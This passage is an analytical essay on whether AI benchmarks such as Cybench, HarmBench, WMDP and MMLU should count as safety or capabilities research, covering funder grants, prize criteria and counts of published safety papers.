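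Open Philanthropy, the funder, describes the grants differently. Its *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* describes support for a benchmark of web-based tasks drawn from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants, and doesn't mention OpenDevin. Its *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* likewise mentions only a benchmark. defun also quotes Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy, who said in the webinar that people who build a benchmark often put some effort into building a capable agent so they can accurately show what existing models can do. He expected grantees to spend most of their effort on measurement.

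These accounts are compatible. A researcher who already develops an agent has an obvious choice of baseline, and any work that helps the agent attempt the new tasks may also improve the product. But neither the post nor the grant descriptions show how much money, if any, went into an agent. The complaint gives good reason to ask for a budget breakdown, because it establishes that the grantees had an interest in better agents, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid for OpenDevin.

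A commenter on the post thought it could be reasonable to pay someone who does both helpful and harmful work to do more of the helpful kind, particularly when the funder can check the result, as with a benchmark. The commenter expected a new benchmark mostly to replace similar ones as a target for developers, while giving everyone else information they would otherwise lack. But the commenter also suspected that many such projects are underwhelming, and so was mildly sceptical of the grants.

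Open Philanthropy became more selective in its next call for benchmarks, in 2025. It preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks, to tests of general skills that lead to them, such as programming. It also asked for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets for developers. The automation of AI research was still among the skills it most wanted to measure, though it recognised that companies have strong economic incentives to improve their models at this. It had already paid for such work under the first call. Open Philanthropy's *Matthew Kenney Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking* records a grant of $397,350 for tests of how well agents can accelerate AI research, and places it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

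### A safety prize for a hacking test

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, ran SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for safety benchmarks. The rules required entries to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that the competition would encourage progress in safety but not general advances in capabilities. Entrants had to publish their code and data by default, but the organisers would decide case by case whether to release data about a dangerous capability.

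Cybench, the collection of hacking tasks, won one of the three first prizes of $50,000. According to the Center for AI Safety's 2025 newsletter announcing the winners, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the judges chose from nearly a hundred entries. They considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. The first-prize winners stood out for their large datasets and their relevance to current safety problems and the most advanced models.

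Cybench fits the criterion about progress poorly, because progress on most benchmarks means a higher score, and a higher score on Cybench means a model is better at hacking. The prize makes more sense as a reward for information, since the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench to evaluate new models. But by that reasoning, a benchmark can count as safety research even if its scores don't separate safety from capabilities, which weakens the rule about delineating the two.

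Three other winners also tested potentially dangerous abilities. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications, and BioLP-bench measures whether models can correct mistakes in biological laboratory protocols. The Situational Awareness Dataset tests, among other things, whether a model can tell an internal evaluation from real use. These three won $20,000 each, which, together with Cybench's prize, brought the total for such benchmarks to $110,000, or 44% of the prize money. The organisers say that the data for all eight winners is public. The winners page lists Hendrycks as one of the four judges. This suggests that a leading proponent of the safety-versus-capabilities test was willing to treat such benchmarks as safety work, though he may not have favoured every winner.

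### Seven benchmarks under different rules

The table below classifies seven benchmarks in three ways. The narrow rule, applied here with the stricter version of the test, counts only direct effects. The middle rule counts uses that the creators could have foreseen. The third approach treats a benchmark as capabilities work if its scores correlate strongly with general capabilities. The percentages are the correlations that Ren and colleagues measured, and the verdicts on foreseeable uses are rough judgements.

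| Benchmark | Direct effects | Foreseeable uses | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Passes | Safety | Safety (−31.4%) |
| ETHICS | Passes | Little effect | Capabilities (82.2%) |
| MT-Bench | Passes | Capabilities | Capabilities (78.7%) |
| WMDP, biology | Passes | Safety | Safety if ignorance earns points (−87.5%), capabilities if knowledge does (87.5%) |
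| Cybench | Passes | Uncertain | Probably capabilities |
| MLAgentBench | Passes | Capabilities | Probably capabilities |
| MMLU | Passes | Capabilities | Capabilities |

Everything passes in the column for direct effects, so a funder that used this rule would have no reason to prefer HarmBench to MMLU.

Publishing ETHICS probably does little to speed up AI, because companies would build more capable models anyway and few customers are likely to choose a model by its score on a test of everyday morality. But more capable models recognise more moral considerations, so ETHICS looks like capabilities work if one judges it by the correlation between its scores and capabilities.

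MT-Bench fails on foreseeable uses because companies that sell chatbots can be expected to compete on the quality of their answers. People also use it to measure alignment, so its creators could truthfully say that safety researchers wanted it. MMLU fails for a similar reason but lacks the connection to alignment. Its scores are part of the capabilities score used to calculate the correlations.

If WMDP is classified by its correlation with general capabilities, the result depends only on which answers earn points. Its most foreseeable use supports classifying it as safety research, because researchers can use it to check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. But a company that sells models to biology laboratories might want them to have some of the same knowledge, which would make this second classification less certain.

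Cybench could count as safety research or not under the middle rule, because governments have used it to look for dangerous capabilities, but a security company could also train a hacking agent on its public tasks. Ren and colleagues did not measure its correlation with general capabilities, but it is probably high, as it was for accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

MLAgentBench does not qualify as safety research under the middle rule because its most obvious users are companies that want to automate their own research. Open Philanthropy still wanted tests like it because it expected them to benefit policy, and such benefits are certain to count only under the broad rule.

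Only HarmBench and WMDP do well in every column, and WMDP does so only when models earn points for not knowing the answers. Yet a test like HarmBench was ineligible for Open Philanthropy's agent call and probably for NSF's programme too. A funder may exclude a benchmark because it wants to fund something else, so exclusion is weak evidence about whether the benchmark is safety research.

### Counts of safety research

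*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in one category. Nine papers were safety evaluations, including tests of dangerous capabilities, and 31 were about better ways to use human feedback.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. In another, they say that METR's tests of whether an AI system can copy itself and survive on its own may help people build more independent agents. They still count evaluations in full. Without the nine evaluations, the total would fall from 80 to 71. A stricter reader might also remove the human-feedback papers because RLHF makes models more useful, which would leave only 40. Removing that whole category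 would go too far, since it includes work on supervising models whose answers people can't easily check. Still, a defensible dispute about definitions could remove up to half of the total.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used software to classify papers for a larger count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "risk", "evaluation" and "benchmarking", then used a language model to identify which of the matching papers concerned safety and reliability. This left 1,178, or about 12.5%.

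The testing and evaluation category explicitly includes performance benchmarking to assess capabilities. A paper first had to qualify as safety research, defined as work that identifies or reduces harms, or makes models safer and more reliable. However, the language model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts. Of two nearly identical programming benchmarks, the one whose abstract mentioned reliability would therefore be more likely to be counted as safety research.

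*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) is broader still. Its list of safety work includes 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on tests of autonomy, 6 on weapons of mass destruction and 5 on measuring progress towards "full human-level generality". The last group is about as close to a pure measurement of capabilities as a benchmark can get. The review warns that its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects, so it is more useful as a guide to what people in the field call safety research than as an exact count.

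Estimates of safety spending also depend on whether agent benchmarks count as safety research. NSF's $20 million and Open Philanthropy's $25 million for agent benchmarks add up to $45 million, but someone who regards agent benchmarks as capabilities research would count only NSF's $20 million.

### Relabelling and wrongful exclusion

A broad definition of safety research lets companies present ordinary product work as safety work. Suppose a company makes 1,000 tasks to train its models to do AI research, then publishes 50 of them as a dangerous-capability evaluation. It could report the cost of all 1,000 as safety spending, even though it made the other 950 only to make its models more capable.

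*Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, separates safety evaluations from commercial ones by purpose. Safety evaluations aim to assess risks, while commercial ones typically focus on performance. This is a sensible way for a company to organise its own tests, but outsiders can't easily observe the company's purpose, and the same tasks can serve both purposes. In the example, the company could honestly say that the 50 public tasks assess a risk and still use them to improve its next model.

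A strict definition causes the opposite mistake. A funder that rejected every benchmark closely correlated with capabilities would probably have rejected Cybench. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy reported that the British and American institutes had used Cybench, a biology benchmark and tasks from METR to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Cybench doesn't measure whether a model can discover the most serious unknown flaws in software, but without these tests the institutes would have had less evidence about two of the most advanced models of the time.

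Companies could build dangerous-capability tests themselves, but Delaney and colleagues argue that a company wants to be able to say its model is safe, so it may prefer a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass. They therefore suggest that governments and philanthropists should support safety evaluations regardless of how much companies do. If outside funders withheld money from these tests to avoid helping capabilities, the companies, which have the strongest reason to make the tests weak, would build a larger share of them.

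### Labelling each part of a project

Some of these disputes arise because one label covers a project's tasks, grader, baseline agent and scores. A funder could classify each part separately. For a project like the one at Carnegie Mellon, the funder might classify improvements to the agent as capabilities work and the published scores as information for outsiders, and classify the tasks and grader by their likely uses.

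If $100,000 of a $500,000 grant went to improving an agent, the funder could report that amount separately, or decline to pay for it and require the team to use an existing agent. The complaint about OpenDevin would then concern that budget item. Labeling the parts of a project separately would also make it easier to release some and withhold others. SafeBench allowed dangerous data to be withheld, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call asked applicants to keep a representative set of test questions out of the published benchmark.

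Labeling the parts of a project separately takes more bookkeeping, and the parts depend on each other, so refusing to pay for a good baseline agent could spoil the measurement. A week of programming may also improve both the test software and the agent, which lets an applicant assign the cost to whichever part the funder prefers. Separate labels are most useful when building an agent is a large and distinct part of the project, and add little when the team only runs existing models on its questions.

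### Stating the expected users and uses

Another possibility is to ask applicants who will use the benchmark and what for. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that this matters even for technical advances in safety, because their effects depend on who receives them and what those people choose to do. It offers no simple way to tell which areas of AI are safe to advance, and says researchers have to consider how others will apply their work.

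An applicant could state who is likely to run the benchmark, who might train on it, whether developers will want a high or a low score, and which decisions the results could change. For MLAgentBench, the applicant would have to explain why governments, and not only companies, would use the results. For WMDP, the score developers want would be the main difference from an ordinary biology exam.

Later events can show whether such a statement was accurate. Cybench's creators hoped in 2024 that policymakers and AI companies would use it to track risk, and by the time it won the prize, two governments' institutes and Anthropic had done so. This confirms the forecast about who would use it, but doesn't show that their decisions made anyone safer.

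The main drawback is that an optimistic forecast is easy to write and hard to check before the money is spent. Reviewers who understand machine learning may know little about how officials make decisions or what investors read. To find out whether applicants forecast well, a funder would have to look for users a year or two later, including companies that have no obligation to disclose their training data. The extra paperwork would also burden a small academic group more than a large company.

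### Giving up the division between safety and capabilities

Richard Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems well but describe research badly. His first reason is that the effects of research are hard to predict. For example, methods for catching a model's mistakes can also produce better training data, and tools for inspecting a model's internals can help engineers get more capable behaviour from it. Great discoveries often apply far outside the problem that led to them, as when studying the stars' motions led to laws that also hold on Earth.

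Ngo's second reason is that safety researchers disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult may regard most current work as useless or harmful, while someone more optimistic may welcome it. His third reason is that most machine-learning research improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to affect general AI much either way. He calls this applications research, and thinks it makes comparing the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading. The capabilities group may include many people who work on ordinary products.

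He proposes sorting research along two scales. One runs from improving a model's average performance to preventing its worst behaviour. The other runs from engineering, through the study of what models do, to the study of how they think. Alignment research would then be work near the end of both scales, capabilities research would be work near the start of both, such as building larger models, and other research would fall in between.

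Ngo's table of examples doesn't include any benchmarks. HarmBench would fit fairly well under the study of worst-case behaviour, and MMLU under average behaviour. Cybench is harder to place because evaluators use it to look for the most dangerous things a model can do, but its score is the share of tasks the model completes. Ngo accepts that placing a field is subjective. A reviewer of the essay liked the approach and suggested more scales, such as whether the work is mathematically precise and whether it studies people as well as AI. These would describe research more fully but also give reviewers more to disagree about.

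A simpler response is to keep the division between alignment and capabilities but define alignment more narrowly. The post *Alignment and capabilities* calls the distinction somewhat fuzzy, but according to one reply it is "not fuzzy at all" if alignment means only methods that will still work when AI is much more capable than people. This definition is clearer, but none of the seven benchmarks meets it, so a funder that used it would have to exclude HarmBench along with MMLU or create a separate budget for measurement.

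The labels give a quick summary to people who need one. Funders have to divide budgets, and a student choosing a career may want to know roughly how many people already work on safety. Without any labels, they would have to compare each project's effects on several risks, such as misuse and loss of control, and decide how much each risk matters.

Published counts have an easier solution, which Delaney and colleagues come close to adopting. They list each kind of research separately, so readers who think that evaluations mainly help capabilities can subtract the nine evaluation papers from the total. But until surveys use the same categories, readers can't tell whether a larger number in a later survey means more safety research or a wider definition.
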